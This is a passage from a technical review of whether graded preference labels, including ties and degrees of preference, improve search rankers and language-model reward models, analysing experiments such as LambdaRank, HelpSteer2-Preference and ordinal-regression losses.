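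| Dataset | Pairs with equal grades | Ordered pairs kept, cut-off at 1 | Ordered pairs kept, cut-off at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web30K | 39% | 82% | 44% |
| Yahoo | 28% | 54% | 66% |
| Istella | 93% | 99% | 78% |

No single cut-off is best for every dataset. On Web30K, the higher one would discard more than half of the page pairs that the assessors' grades put in order. On Istella, the lower one loses only 1% of such pairs, but both pages in each lost pair are relevant to some extent. Those pages are the candidates for the top of the list, where nDCG gives the most weight, so a count of lost pairs understates the damage.

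### Whether grades change which system wins

Using graded rather than binary labels can reverse a comparison between two search engines. Suppose one engine returns a grade-3 page followed by two irrelevant pages, and the other returns three grade-1 pages. With graded labels, the first engine has the higher discounted sum, 7 to 2.13. If every page of grade 1 or above is simply counted as relevant, the second engine has the higher sum, 2.13 to 1.

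For many years, TREC counted a document as relevant if it had even one sentence on the topic, so its results could hide the difference between an engine that found excellent documents and one that found marginal ones. In *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents*, Voorhees tested whether this happened. Assessors for TREC's web search task graded documents on a three-point scale and also selected the best page for each topic. The systems' relative performance differed depending on whether the evaluation counted all relevant documents or only some of them.

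Counting only the best pages leaves less data to average over, because few pages get high grades. In Web30K, for instance, 2.7% of pages have a grade of 3 or 4. This helps explain why the study's scores based on a single best page depended so much on the assessor. nDCG counts every relevant page but gives more credit to the better ones, so evaluators don't have to choose between counting only the best pages and treating all relevant pages alike.

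*On the reliability of information retrieval metrics based on graded relevance* compares 14 graded measures with 10 binary ones on three sets of systems and topics from NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart to TREC. It examines how stable each measure is, how well it separates one system from another, and how similar the resulting rankings are. The best graded measures were at least as stable and sensitive as the traditional binary ones, which is evidence that grades are not too noisy to be useful. Among the graded measures that depend on position in the list, nDCG did best, provided that it included results far enough down the list.

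Binary labels are sometimes enough, though. *On Effectiveness Measures and Relevance Functions in Ranking INEX Systems* (2005), which concerns searches within structured documents, reports evidence that when comparing systems, it is reasonable to assume that binary labels are enough and to ignore ties. Those ties seem to be items that a system placed at the same rank, not items with equal grades.

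These results are compatible. Grades make a difference when one system is better at finding excellent pages and another is better at finding merely relevant ones. If one system is better at both, it will also score higher on a binary measure. These results don't show that a ranker learns more from grades, because they come from evaluation, which only adds up labels, and a ranker has to generalize from the labels it is trained on.

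### Whether training on grades makes better rankers

The first RankNet experiments suggest that a ranker can do well without information about how much better one result is than another. Burges and colleagues used 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine to compare RankNet with several other methods, including PRank, an ordinal regression method that learns thresholds between grades. RankNet and PRank were given the same grades, but RankNet used only their order. The simplest version of RankNet reached an nDCG@15 of 0.477, compared with 0.412 for the corresponding version of PRank. An improved PRank that averaged many models reached 0.454, and adding a hidden layer to RankNet raised its score to 0.488.

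Burges and colleagues had predicted something like this. They argued that a search engine only needs to put pages in the right order, and that assigning each page the correct grade is a harder problem than necessary. However, unlike RankNet, PRank also adjusts its parameters one page at a time and doesn't use the logistic loss, so the gap can't be attributed to thresholds alone.

LambdaRank does use degrees, and it usually did better than RankNet. In *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, Burges and colleagues compared the two on three datasets:

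- On artificial data, with 10,000 training queries and labels free of human error, LambdaRank was clearly ahead.
- On web search data, also with 10,000 training queries, LambdaRank without a hidden layer matched RankNet with one when the score counted more of the top ten positions. The new training rule was therefore worth about as much as a more powerful model.
- On company intranet searches, with only 400 queries, LambdaRank had higher averages, but the difference was not statistically significant.

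Unlike RankNet, LambdaRank weights pairs by both their grades and their positions. Weighting by position would help even with binary labels, as the example with 20 pages shows, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from the grades.

Yan and colleagues compared several ways to use the same grades in one neural network, which is closer to the present question. Squared error trains the model to predict the grades as evenly spaced numbers. Classification predicts a probability for each grade and ignores their order. Ordinal regression learns thresholds on a single score, much as Afsharrad and colleagues later did for reward models. Yan and colleagues tested each method alone and combined with LambdaLoss. The table gives nDCG@10.

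| Training loss | Web30K | Yahoo | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.500 | 0.772 | 0.712 |
| Classification | 0.503 | 0.772 | 0.711 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.495 | 0.769 | 0.715 |
| LambdaLoss | 0.506 | 0.772 | 0.731 |
| LambdaLoss with squared error | 0.505 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| LambdaLoss with classification | 0.511 | 0.773 | 0.729 |
| LambdaLoss with ordinal regression | 0.507 | 0.772 | 0.732 |

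Learning the thresholds did not produce better rankings than assuming that the grades were evenly spaced. Ordinal regression was slightly worse than squared error on two datasets and slightly better on the third. This slightly weakens one argument for using ordinal regression in reward modelling, which is that developers don't have to choose the spacing themselves. In search, at least, a bad guess about the spacing seems to have made the rankings only a little worse, if at all.

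On Istella, LambdaLoss was clearly better than the losses that only train a model to predict grades. In that dataset 96% of pages are irrelevant, and they dominate a loss that treats all pages alike. On the other two datasets, LambdaLoss had a small lead or none. Adding a grade-prediction loss to LambdaLoss improved results slightly, and the best combination on each dataset beat LambdaLoss alone by 0.001 to 0.005. The best combination on Yahoo used another kind of ordinal regression and scored 0.774. Yan and colleagues report that these best results are significantly better than the ranking baselines.

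The experiment also tested whether the scores correspond to grades, which nDCG does not measure. The researchers fitted thresholds to the scores from the model trained with LambdaLoss and used those thresholds to predict each page's grade. On Yahoo the predictions were right 30% of the time, compared with 53% for classification. Guessing grade 1 for every page would have been right about 36% of the time. Yet the two models ranked pages equally well. LambdaLoss compares pages only within a query, so training does not make a score of 2 mean the same thing for different queries. The same is true of reward models, whose zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

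High accuracy can also be misleading. On Istella, the most accurate methods got about 96% of grades right, roughly what a model would get by grading every page as irrelevant.

Every method in these comparisons had access to all the grades. An experiment could isolate what the grades contribute by training LambdaRank once on the full grades and once on grades made binary by a cut-off, then scoring both rankers with graded nDCG. Both rankers would see the same pages and weight pairs by position. The shares of ordered pairs that survive a cut-off suggest that the loss from using binary grades would vary between datasets and would be largest on Web30K if the cut-off were at grade 2.

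Results may also vary because labels in the middle of the scale are noisy. When Gao and colleagues needed a small set of trustworthy queries to guide the selection of extra training data, they picked those whose pages were mostly labeled either highly relevant or not relevant. They assumed that these labels were the least noisy, and the extra data increased nDCG. Meta made a similar assumption about preferences when it trained Llama 3 only on pairs with a clear winner. Both groups used grades to decide which labels to trust rather than to teach the model how large a difference was.

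### Whether pairs with equal grades help

Most early methods ignored pairs of pages with the same grade. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* describes three methods that learn from pairs, RankSVM, RankNet and GBRank, and writes the objective for each as a sum over pairs in which one page has the higher grade. The methods differ only in the shape of the loss. RankSVM's loss, for example, is zero once d reaches 1, while the logistic loss keeps falling as d grows.

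Burges and colleagues tested whether this wastes information. They generated artificial pages with 50 numerical features each, computed each page's true value from a random polynomial, and divided the values into six grades. They then trained RankNet with and without half-labels on the pairs with equal grades. The table shows the share of test pairs each version ordered correctly.

| Pages in training | Pairs without equal grades | Accuracy | Pairs with equal grades included | Accuracy |
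|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,060 | 59.5% | 2,450 | 59.6% |
| 500 | 10,282 | 67.0% | 12,250 | 66.9% |
| 1,000 | 20,452 | 68.1% | 24,500 | 68.2% |
| 5,000 | 101,858 | 69.0% | 122,500 | 68.8% |

The largest difference is 0.2 percentage points, and neither version is consistently ahead. The researchers concluded that training on ties makes little difference, at least for data of this kind. Half-labels showed no benefit even with only 100 pages, where any reduction in overfitting should have helped most.

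Three features of the test make it a weak guide to preference labels. First, only 16–17% of the pairs had equal grades, so the half-labels had little influence compared with the ordinary pairs. Second, the polynomial was hard for the network to learn, so accuracy levelled off near 69%. Extra labels can do little for a model that can't represent the pattern in them. Third, accuracy measured only whether pairs were in the right order, so a model would get no credit for giving two equally good pages nearly the same score.

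Real search data can have the opposite problem of far too many equal grades. On Istella, an estimated 93% of pairs have equal grades, or about 13 for every ordered pair, and nearly all of them are pairs of irrelevant pages. If a developer gave each one a half-label at full weight, most of the training would go into making irrelevant pages score alike. Leaving such pairs out is sensible when the aim is to put good pages at the top.

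Equal grades are also weaker evidence that two pages are equally good than a tie is for two responses, because assessors usually grade each page separately instead of comparing them. In the artificial data, two pages with the same grade almost always had different true values, so the half-label was a slightly wrong target for nearly every such pair.

### From ranked pages to pairs of responses

RankNet's loss carries over to reward models unchanged, but LambdaRank's weights fail to reflect the degree of preference when each prompt has only two responses. Suppose a developer codes "slightly better" as grades 1 and 0, and "much better" as grades 3 and 0. A swap always exchanges the same two positions, and nDCG divides by the score of the best order, so it changes by 0.37 in both cases. Without that division, the changes would be 0.37 and 2.58. The method would then become the scaled loss, with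 "much better" counting seven times as much as "slightly better", and the developer would again be choosing weights by hand.

LambdaRank's loss, which concentrates on the top of the ranking, makes more sense when each prompt has several responses, especially if the developer uses the reward model to pick the best of many. The user then sees only the top response, so ranking mistakes near the bottom are harmless.

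A policy trained by reinforcement learning, however, responds to the scores themselves. A search user loses nothing when a ranker scores two equally relevant pages 0 and 3, because either order is equally good. But if a reward model gives those scores to two equally good responses, the best policy at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 20, moving away from the reference policy for no benefit. If the gap reflects something irrelevant, such as length, the policy will learn to produce more of it. Search researchers could therefore drop equal-grade pairs with little loss in nDCG, but a developer who drops ties removes the labels that would have closed such gaps.

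## Reward model experiments with simulated labels

The effect of label format is hard to isolate with human data, because projects that offer a tie option usually also use different prompts and annotators from those that don't. A simulation can hold everything else fixed. A strong reward model, called the oracle, stands in for the population of annotators and assigns each pair of responses a "true" preference probability. Researchers then draw binary or graded labels from that probability, train a smaller reward model on each set of labels and compare the results.

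### One oracle and four label formats

Liu, Pan and colleagues used this design to test their theory that finer labels are less noisy. Their oracle was a 27-billion-parameter reward model from the company Skywork, and the response pairs came from Skywork's public preference data. They divided the oracle's reward differences by 20/3 before converting them to probabilities. For example, if the oracle scored response A 5.65 points above response B, the division lowered the probability that people prefer A from 99.6% to 70%.

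Each label is drawn from the two scale levels nearest the oracle's probability, weighted so that the labels average to that probability. The table shows how this works for the 70% pair.

| Format | Labels for a pair with a true probability of 70% |
|---|---|
| Binary | "A is better" 70% of the time, "B is better" 30% |
| Three-level | "A is better" 40%, tie 60% |
| Five-level | "A is slightly better" (0.8) 67%, tie 33% |
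| Exact | 0.7 every time |

Only the binary labels ever favour the response that the oracle scored lower. The researchers chose the divisor so that about half of the three-level labels would be ties. Binary labelling in effect decides each of those ties at random, so about a quarter of all binary labels favour the lower-scored response.

The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on each format, then measured accuracy on RewardBench. The noise column is an original estimate of how much of the binary labels' variance each format removes, assuming the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

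| Format | Noise removed (estimate) | Llama accuracy | Gemma accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0% | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three-level | 75% | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five-level | 93% | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact | 100% | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding the middle label produced most of the gain, 3.5 of Llama's 5.2 points and 3.4 of Gemma's 4.6, which is roughly in line with that label's share of the noise. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and nothing for Gemma. If people labeled like the oracle, a developer would get most of the benefit of graded labels just by offering a tie option.

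On held-out pairs from the same dataset, however, the four formats differed no more than repeated runs of the same format did. A possible explanation comes from *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), which trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. The average difference in reward between the two responses halved once 16% of labels were wrong for one model and 33% for another, but accuracy did not follow the same pattern. Random errors partly cancel out across similar pairs, so a reward model can still learn which response is better while underestimating by how much.

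The same experiments may help explain why noise mattered more on RewardBench. As the share of swapped labels rose to half, the correlation between reward and response length grew from 0.16 to 0.39. A reward model that relies on length could do well on familiar kinds of pairs but fail on new ones. Liu, Pan and colleagues did not test whether this happened to their models.

Softer training targets could also help without adding information about individual pairs. *GRAM* (2025) reports that label smoothing was critical for its reward models. Smoothing moves the same fraction of the target probability away from the annotator's choice on every pair, so it doesn't indicate which pairs are close. Liu, Pan and colleagues did not include smoothed binary labels in their comparison.

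More importantly, the comparison omits a binary label that always follows the oracle, much as a majority vote of many annotators would, so it can't separate the value of knowing that two responses are close from the value of having fewer wrong labels.

### Changing the share of ties

Liu, Pan and colleagues held the number of training pairs constant and varied the share that were ties. Accuracy changed little and showed no steady trend as the share of ties rose. Training on ties alone failed, as one would expect, since a model that gives every response the same score fits those labels perfectly.

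The reward models' predicted probabilities changed much more. Their error is the average loss against the oracle's probabilities, and a model that gave every pair even odds would have an error of 0.69. Gemma's error was 6.48 with no ties and 0.60 when a quarter of the pairs were ties. Without ties, the model was so overconfident that its error was far higher than that of even odds. To incur a loss of 6.48 on a pair where 80% of people prefer A, a model that correctly favours A would need a reward difference of about 32, which makes its predicted probability practically 100%.

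The paper's appendix explains this result. The ties and wins in this test came from the same three-level sampling rule, so no win went against the oracle. If the true probabilities are spread evenly, the better response has an average probability of 83% in pairs labelled as wins and 67% in pairs labelled as ties. Training only on wins therefore teaches the model to treat an 83% preference as certain, with no contradictory labels to limit the scores, while training only on ties teaches it to treat a 67% preference as an even split. The two errors cancel out when wins and ties appear in their natural proportions, about half and half.

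Even a smaller share of ties keeps the optimal score difference d finite. If the better response wins in 75% of a group of similar pairs and the other 25% are ties, the average label is 0.875, and the loss is lowest at d = 1.95.

Real annotators sometimes prefer the worse response even when they could have marked a tie, and those labels would also limit the scores. In the Rao–Kupper example with a true difference of 2, discarding ties led to a learned difference of 2.80, which is too large but finite. The fall from 6.48 to 0.60 therefore probably exaggerates the effect of ties on a reward model trained on human labels.

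A developer could also correct much of this error without ties. If a model's scores are all too far apart by a similar factor, dividing them by a constant chosen on held-out pairs makes its probabilities more realistic without changing its accuracy. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement from ties would remain after this rescaling. Testing that would require comparing the rescaled models to see whether the one trained with ties was better at telling close pairs from clear ones.

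The two experiments are consistent with each other if wrong labels explain most of the RewardBench gain. Adding a middle label improved accuracy by more than 3 points when a quarter of the binary labels contradicted the oracle. In the other experiment, none of the wins contradicted the oracle, and adding ties improved the predicted probabilities but did little for accuracy.

### When language models label the ties

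Liu, Ge and Zhu tested the Rao–Kupper loss in simulations. In the simplest one, they generated a random reward function and drew labels from the Rao–Kupper model. They trained one network with the Rao–Kupper loss and another with the ordinary loss, breaking ties at random for the second. The first network estimated reward differences more accurately at every setting of the tie parameter ν, by 0.021 at ν = 2, 0.024 at ν = 5 and 0.035 at ν = 10.

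These gains are smaller than the theorem might suggest. Its formula implies that random tie-breaking shrinks small differences by about 11% at ν = 2 and 67% at ν = 10, a sixfold increase, but the measured advantage grew only 1.7-fold. The paper reports only the gap between the two networks' errors, so the share of the error that the tie loss removed is unclear. The test also favours the tie loss, because the labels came from the same model that this loss assumes.

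They also tried their correction for datasets without ties on Anthropic's preference data. A 160-million-parameter language model picked the preferred response 53.3% of the time after ordinary DPO and 60.4% with the correction at ν = 5. The corrected version of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy beat the ordinary DPO version in 55.8% of comparisons with a clear winner when Llama 3 70B was the judge, and in 53.7% when Qwen2 72B was.

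The theorem can't explain the gain in accuracy. Shrinkage never changes which response has the higher reward, so undoing it should not change accuracy. The algorithm as the paper describes it would also increase the shrinkage. It subtracts the bias term from d, and that term is negative when d is positive, so the loss is computed with a larger d. This would shrink a true difference of 2 to 1.27, while ordinary training shrinks it to 1.61. The correction probably helped because it changed how much each pair affected the model's updates, which can matter a lot for a small model trained for one pass over its data.

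Liu, Ge and Zhu wanted human labels with ties for their main test but could not afford to collect them. Instead, they used Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B to judge whether the two responses in each of Anthropic's pairs were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama marked 847 (about 0.5%) as ties and Qwen marked 3,553 (about 2%). The datasets differ, but MultiPref's 26% is so much higher that it suggests these models mark ties much less readily than people do.

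Because so few ties would have had almost no effect on training, the researchers built smaller datasets with different shares of ties. They trained one policy with ordinary DPO, using the original human choice for every pair, and another with the Rao–Kupper loss at ν = 5. The Rao–Kupper policy's win rate rose with the share of ties. With Llama's ties and Qwen as the judge, it stayed above 50% once ties made up more than a fifth of the data. With Qwen's ties and Llama as the judge, the results were slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to Qwen's looser standard for a tie.

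The win rate was well above 50% when the data contained only ties, but this is consistent with the failure of reward models trained on ties alone, because the policy did not learn anything from the ties. DPO normally starts with a copy of the reference policy, so d is 0 for every pair, which is where the loss on a tie is lowest. Training only on ties therefore barely changes the policy. It still beat a policy that DPO had trained on the human choices for those pairs, which is evidence that forced choices between nearly equal responses can do harm.

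At intermediate shares, the two policies also differ in how they learn from wins. With ν = 5, the Rao–Kupper loss subtracts 1.61 from d on every win, which acts as a required margin. Liu, Ge and Zhu did not train a policy with this margin after discarding the ties, so their results do not show how much the ties themselves contributed.

### Related simulations from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of label formats with a different oracle. The closest recent tests come from other settings.

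*RENEW* (2026) trains world models, which predict how an environment will change, from an oracle's choices between pairs of predictions. The oracle declares a tie only when both predictions have exactly the same error. The researchers compared dropping ties with using half-labels in a maze, a sliding puzzle and the box-pushing game Sokoban. In Sokoban, half-labels lowered a standard method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. The confidence intervals overlapped in both cases. The researchers concluded that their method was not sensitive to the choice. The oracle makes no mistakes, so the result is consistent with ties improving accuracy little when the other labels are already correct.

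*ResponseRank* tests response time as a signal of preference strength. Its simulated annotators usually answer faster when their preference is stronger, but some are faster overall, so the method ranks each annotator's comparisons separately. It then trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to comparisons answered faster. The method needed 61–83% of the data to match a Bradley–Terry model trained on all of it.

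When the researchers shuffled the response times as a control, the advantage disappeared, so it came from the information in the times and not from the form of the loss. They also generated some of the choices with a psychological model of decision-making that the method does not assume. Both checks make the test more convincing than a simulation in which the labels and the loss share the same assumptions. However, the reward model was a small network trained on artificial items, so the advantage may not carry over to language models.

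### What simulated labels take for granted

The oracle experiment can't test the averaging assumption, because the sampling rule guarantees it. Simulated annotators never mark a tie to avoid a decision, and they all mean the same thing by "slightly better". Even Liu, Pan and colleagues use two different numbers for that phrase in their paper and a third, 60%, in their summary for general readers. Simulations could vary these habits and measure how much inconsistency cancels the benefit of finer labels.

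The size of the benefit also depends on the number the researchers divided the oracle's scores by. With a smaller divisor, more probabilities would be close to 0 or 1, so binary labels would rarely be wrong and finer labels would have less noise to remove. Their choice is plausible, though. If the probabilities are spread evenly, two people drawn from the simulated population would agree on 67% of binary labels, and real annotators often do little better.

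Graded labels from an oracle also give a 1-billion-parameter model information from a much larger one. A label of 0.8 approximates the probability the larger model assigned to one response being better, and an exact label is that probability. Training a small model on a large one's probabilities is an established technique called knowledge distillation. A person who marks "slightly better" may not have such a precise judgment, so the results for five-level and exact labels are likely to overstate what human grades can add.

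The oracle's labels also differ somewhat from human preferences. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) classes even the original labels in Skywork's dataset as synthetic. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork write that the best open reward models do poorly on most existing benchmarks, so a high score on RewardBench alone is limited evidence that a model matches human preferences.

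Direct comparisons with human labels show a similar gap. In *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), a reward model's labels matched the majority of human annotators 71% of the time. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) replaced the human labels on chatbot comparisons with a language model judge's labels, which matched the originals 68% of the time. Noise in the human votes explains part of that mismatch. Under the even spread of probabilities assumed above, a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match a single person's vote only 75% of the time.

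A single oracle also cannot represent split opinions, because it gives a probability of 50% only when it scores the two responses equally. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels can represent such a split only by shrinking the reward difference. One of the paper's datasets instead uses ten reward models as simulated voters, which can strongly favor different responses.

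## Reward model experiments with human graded labels

Several teams have trained reward models on graded labels from people instead of a simulation. Most of their experiments test whether a model trained with a loss that uses the degree of preference picks the better response more often than a model trained on the same pairs with the ordinary loss, which ignores the degree.

### The margin that Meta added and then dropped

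In an early large test in 2023, Meta trained a helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 with no required margin, with small margins and with large ones. The margin raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about half a percentage point overall, and by a little over one point on pairs marked "significantly better". Large margins helped most on those clear pairs but slightly lowered accuracy on the most similar ones. Margins also produce more extreme scores, which is a concern because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to the spread of rewards.

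Accuracy depended far more on how clearly one response was better than on the margin in the loss. Meta's final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of the pairs labeled "significantly better" but only 55% of those labeled "negligibly better / unsure". Annotators also agreed with one another less when the two responses were similar, so no loss function could have raised accuracy much on those pairs.

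For Llama 3, Meta removed the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures. One explanation may be that a reward model with enough binary labels can learn the strength of a preference from similar pairs. The margin may also have mattered less because Meta had started to discard pairs with weak preferences. If the remaining pairs have margins of 3 and 2, the margin is close to a constant and provides little information about degree. Meta also had annotators edit some preferred responses to improve them, which produced rankings of three responses. These rankings carry some information about degree without any grades.

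An experiment in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) fits the second explanation. The researchers estimated the strength of each preference from reward models' scores and used it to set the margin. The margin helped only slightly on the strongest pairs alone, because those responses were already far apart. Adding it to all the data helped more. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) also sets the margin without human grades, using the reward model's confidence instead. It concludes that a good margin separates strong responses from weak ones without overpenalizing subtle differences. Because neither study used human grades, they provide evidence about the loss but don't show what human grades add.

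### Three losses on the same 70-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues compared the losses directly when they built HelpSteer2-Preference. Their guidelines tied each degree of preference to a kind of fault, with "slightly better" for differences in style or clarity between two correct responses and "much better" for cases where only one response was correct. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 6,766 pairs and tested it on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The overall score is the average accuracy across the four.

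They also trained a regression model to predict the helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4, that people gave each response on its own. They then used that model as a second starting point for training with the three losses.

| Training loss | Score, starting from the chat model | Score, starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Required margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
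| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |

The scaled loss scored 1.0 to 1.2 points higher than the ordinary loss from both starting points. Adding a margin to the ordinary loss left the overall score unchanged at 91.5 in one case and raised it by 0.3 points in the other. In the unchanged case, safety rose from 90.5 to 94.6, while reasoning fell from 97.9 to 94.8.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin loss keeps correcting pairs that the model already orders correctly, while the scaled loss gives its largest penalties to serious mistakes. The slopes of the two losses support this. If the model scores the wrong response 3 points higher, the margin loss has a slope of magnitude about 1 whether the label is "slightly" or "much" better. The scaled loss has a slope of magnitude 0.95 for "slightly" better and 2.86 for "much" better.

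The scaled loss may therefore help by giving more weight in training to clear pairs, whose labels are more reliable, as Wang and colleagues note, without teaching the model how large the difference in reward should be. They could have tested this explanation by training a model with the ordinary loss on only the "better" and "much better" pairs. If that model had also reached 92.7, the degrees would have been useful mainly for selecting clear pairs.

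The experiment can't show how useful ties are for training, because the researchers removed the pairs whose average label rounded to 0. RewardBench has no ties either, and it counts a pair as correct whenever the model scores the preferred response higher, regardless of the margin.

### Ratings against comparisons

HelpSteer2-Preference also tests whether ratings or comparisons are more useful, since the same people gave both for the same responses. The reward model trained by regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the one trained on comparisons with the best loss scored 92.7. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels.

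The regression and comparison models were closely but not exactly matched. Regression made two passes over its data, while the comparison models made only one because a second pass led them to overfit. Ratings also let a model learn from equally rated responses. If two responses are both rated 3, regression pulls both scores towards 3, whereas pairs that averaged to a tie were left out of the comparison models' training data.

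The two kinds of label partly complement each other. Further training the ratings model on real comparisons raised its score to 93.7, while training it on comparisons derived from the ratings gave 92.9, no better than the starting point. The gain therefore came from asking people to compare the responses, not from the extra training alone. The order of training also mattered. A model trained on comparisons first and ratings second reached only 92.2, possibly because the first stage leaves the model's outputs on a very different scale from the ratings. The outputs of the team's best model, which was trained on comparisons last, ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, while ratings run from 0 to 4.

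A developer who wants to keep only responses above a certain quality can set a cut-off on predicted ratings, because a 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt, while scores learned from comparisons have no such fixed meaning.

### Ordinal regression against hand-set numbers

Afsharrad and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of losses for graded labels. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 with each of six losses. Three of the losses use numbers set by hand: the required margin, the scaled loss and soft labels. The other three learn thresholds: ordinal regression with mirrored thresholds (symmetric), ordinal regression with free thresholds (asymmetric), and the all-threshold loss. The table gives average scores on RewardBench, with the best in each row in bold.

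| Dataset and model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Symmetric | Asymmetric | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
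| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** | 68.5 | 67.4 |

Symmetric ordinal regression has the best average in three of the six settings and ties for last in one of the others. On RM-Bench, a test built around subtle differences and misleading style, it is best in four of six. The next table shows how often symmetric ordinal regression beat each hand-set loss.

| Alternative | RewardBench: won, lost, equal | Average lead | RM-Bench: won, lost, equal | Average lead |
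|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required margin | 5, 0, 1 | 3.1 | 4, 2, 0 | 1.0 |
| Scaled | 3, 3, 0 | 1.8 | 6, 0, 0 | 1.8 |
| Soft label | 5, 1, 0 | 4.7 | 6, 0, 0 | 3.9 |

This is a good record, but the results for the other two threshold losses weaken the case that the gains came from learning thresholds. On RewardBench, the asymmetric and all-threshold losses both average about 75, slightly below the margin loss and more than a point below the scaled loss.

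The gap between the symmetric and asymmetric versions is also suspicious. They differ only in whether the model learns three thresholds or six, yet the symmetric version scores 3.4 points higher on average and 7.9 points higher in one setting. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that people's preferences are symmetric. But if they are, the asymmetric version should learn nearly symmetric thresholds and perform about as well. Three extra parameters are unlikely to make a model with billions of parameters overfit. Much of the gap probably comes from variation between training runs, and the researchers used only one random seed.

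Tuning may also have helped the threshold losses. The researchers tried six values of the threshold penalty and five learning rates for the thresholds. They list no similar search for the losses that use margins, weights or target probabilities, even though they criticize those losses for needing one.

The two results tables omit the ordinary loss, so readers can use them to compare ways of using degrees of preference, but not to tell whether using those degrees works better than ignoring them.

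### Predicting the degree of preference

Ordinal regression also predicts a grade for each pair. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetric version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. It predicted the exact grade for 60.2% of the training pairs, about twice the rate on the test pairs.

The training and test sets together contain 9,125 pairs, which matches the size of HelpSteer2-Preference before Wang and colleagues removed pairs whose labels averaged to 0. In that full dataset, 22% of labels are 0 and 33% are slight preferences. A model that always predicted a tie would therefore be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55%. Ordinal regression clearly beats this baseline, but by less than its raw figures suggest.

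Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to the scores of models already trained with the three hand-set losses. The best results were 16.1% of predictions exactly right and 48.7% within one grade. The researchers concluded that a model must learn the thresholds and the rewards together. However, always predicting a tie would have beaten all three models, which suggests that the fitting went wrong. The researchers fitted the thresholds on training pairs, whose labels the models had already seen, so fitting them on held-out pairs would be a fairer test.

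### What the label noise tests show

Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every training label up or down one grade with equal probability, and accuracy barely changed. They call this noise systematic and say the learned thresholds absorb it, but the errors largely cancelled out because the direction of each shift was random. A one-grade shift also never reverses a preference, since "slightly better" becomes either a tie or "better". To imitate annotators who consistently exaggerate, the researchers would have had to move every preference away from a tie.

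After the full shift, most labels had the wrong degree, but the model ranked responses about as well as before. Moving a label up or down by one grade therefore seems to have little effect on RewardBench accuracy.

Replacing labels with random ones lowered the average score more, from 84.3 to 80.4 with a quarter of the labels replaced, to 75.7 with half and to 53.2 with all of them. The researchers describe the model with a quarter replaced as matching the one trained on the original labels, which is true on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench. They did not train a model with any other loss on the noisy labels, so the test can't show that ordinal regression is more robust than the alternatives.

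### The claim of 87% smaller errors

When a reward model ranks a pair wrongly, Afsharrad and colleagues measure the size of its error as the amount by which the worse response outscores the better one. On RewardBench, this error averaged 3.83 for a model trained with the ordinary loss and 0.50 for one trained with symmetric ordinal regression, a fall of 87%. They conclude that their model makes its mistakes with low confidence, on pairs that really are ambiguous.

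The comparison is valid only if a point of reward means the same thing in both models, which is probably not the case. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes its errors ten times larger without changing any ranking. The threshold penalty limited the scale of the ordinal model's rewards, while the ordinary loss had no such penalty.

Judging roughly from the largest errors, nearly all of the 87% reduction in average error could be a difference in the units of the two models' scores. The largest error was about 20 for the ordinary model and 2.5 for the ordinal one, a factor of 8, and the average errors differ by a factor of 7.6. Dividing the ordinary model's scores by 8 would therefore make both errors almost equal to the ordinal model's.

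A fairer measure would divide each model's errors by its typical reward difference on the pairs it gets right. Another would rescale both models on held-out data and then compare how much probability each gives to its wrong answers. Developers can already correct for a reward model's overall scale by changing β when they train a policy, so smaller raw errors alone don't make a reward model safer to use.

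The number of errors doesn't depend on the scale, and it fell by 35%, from 433 to 282. This is the paper's only comparison between ordinal regression and the ordinary loss, and it used one run of each. The count of 282 is also hard to reconcile with the main results. The ordinal model's category scores in those results imply a minimum of nearly 400 errors, according to a calculation made for this report from the number of pairs in each RewardBench category. The error analysis may have used a different saved version of the model.

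### Grades as regions of a scale

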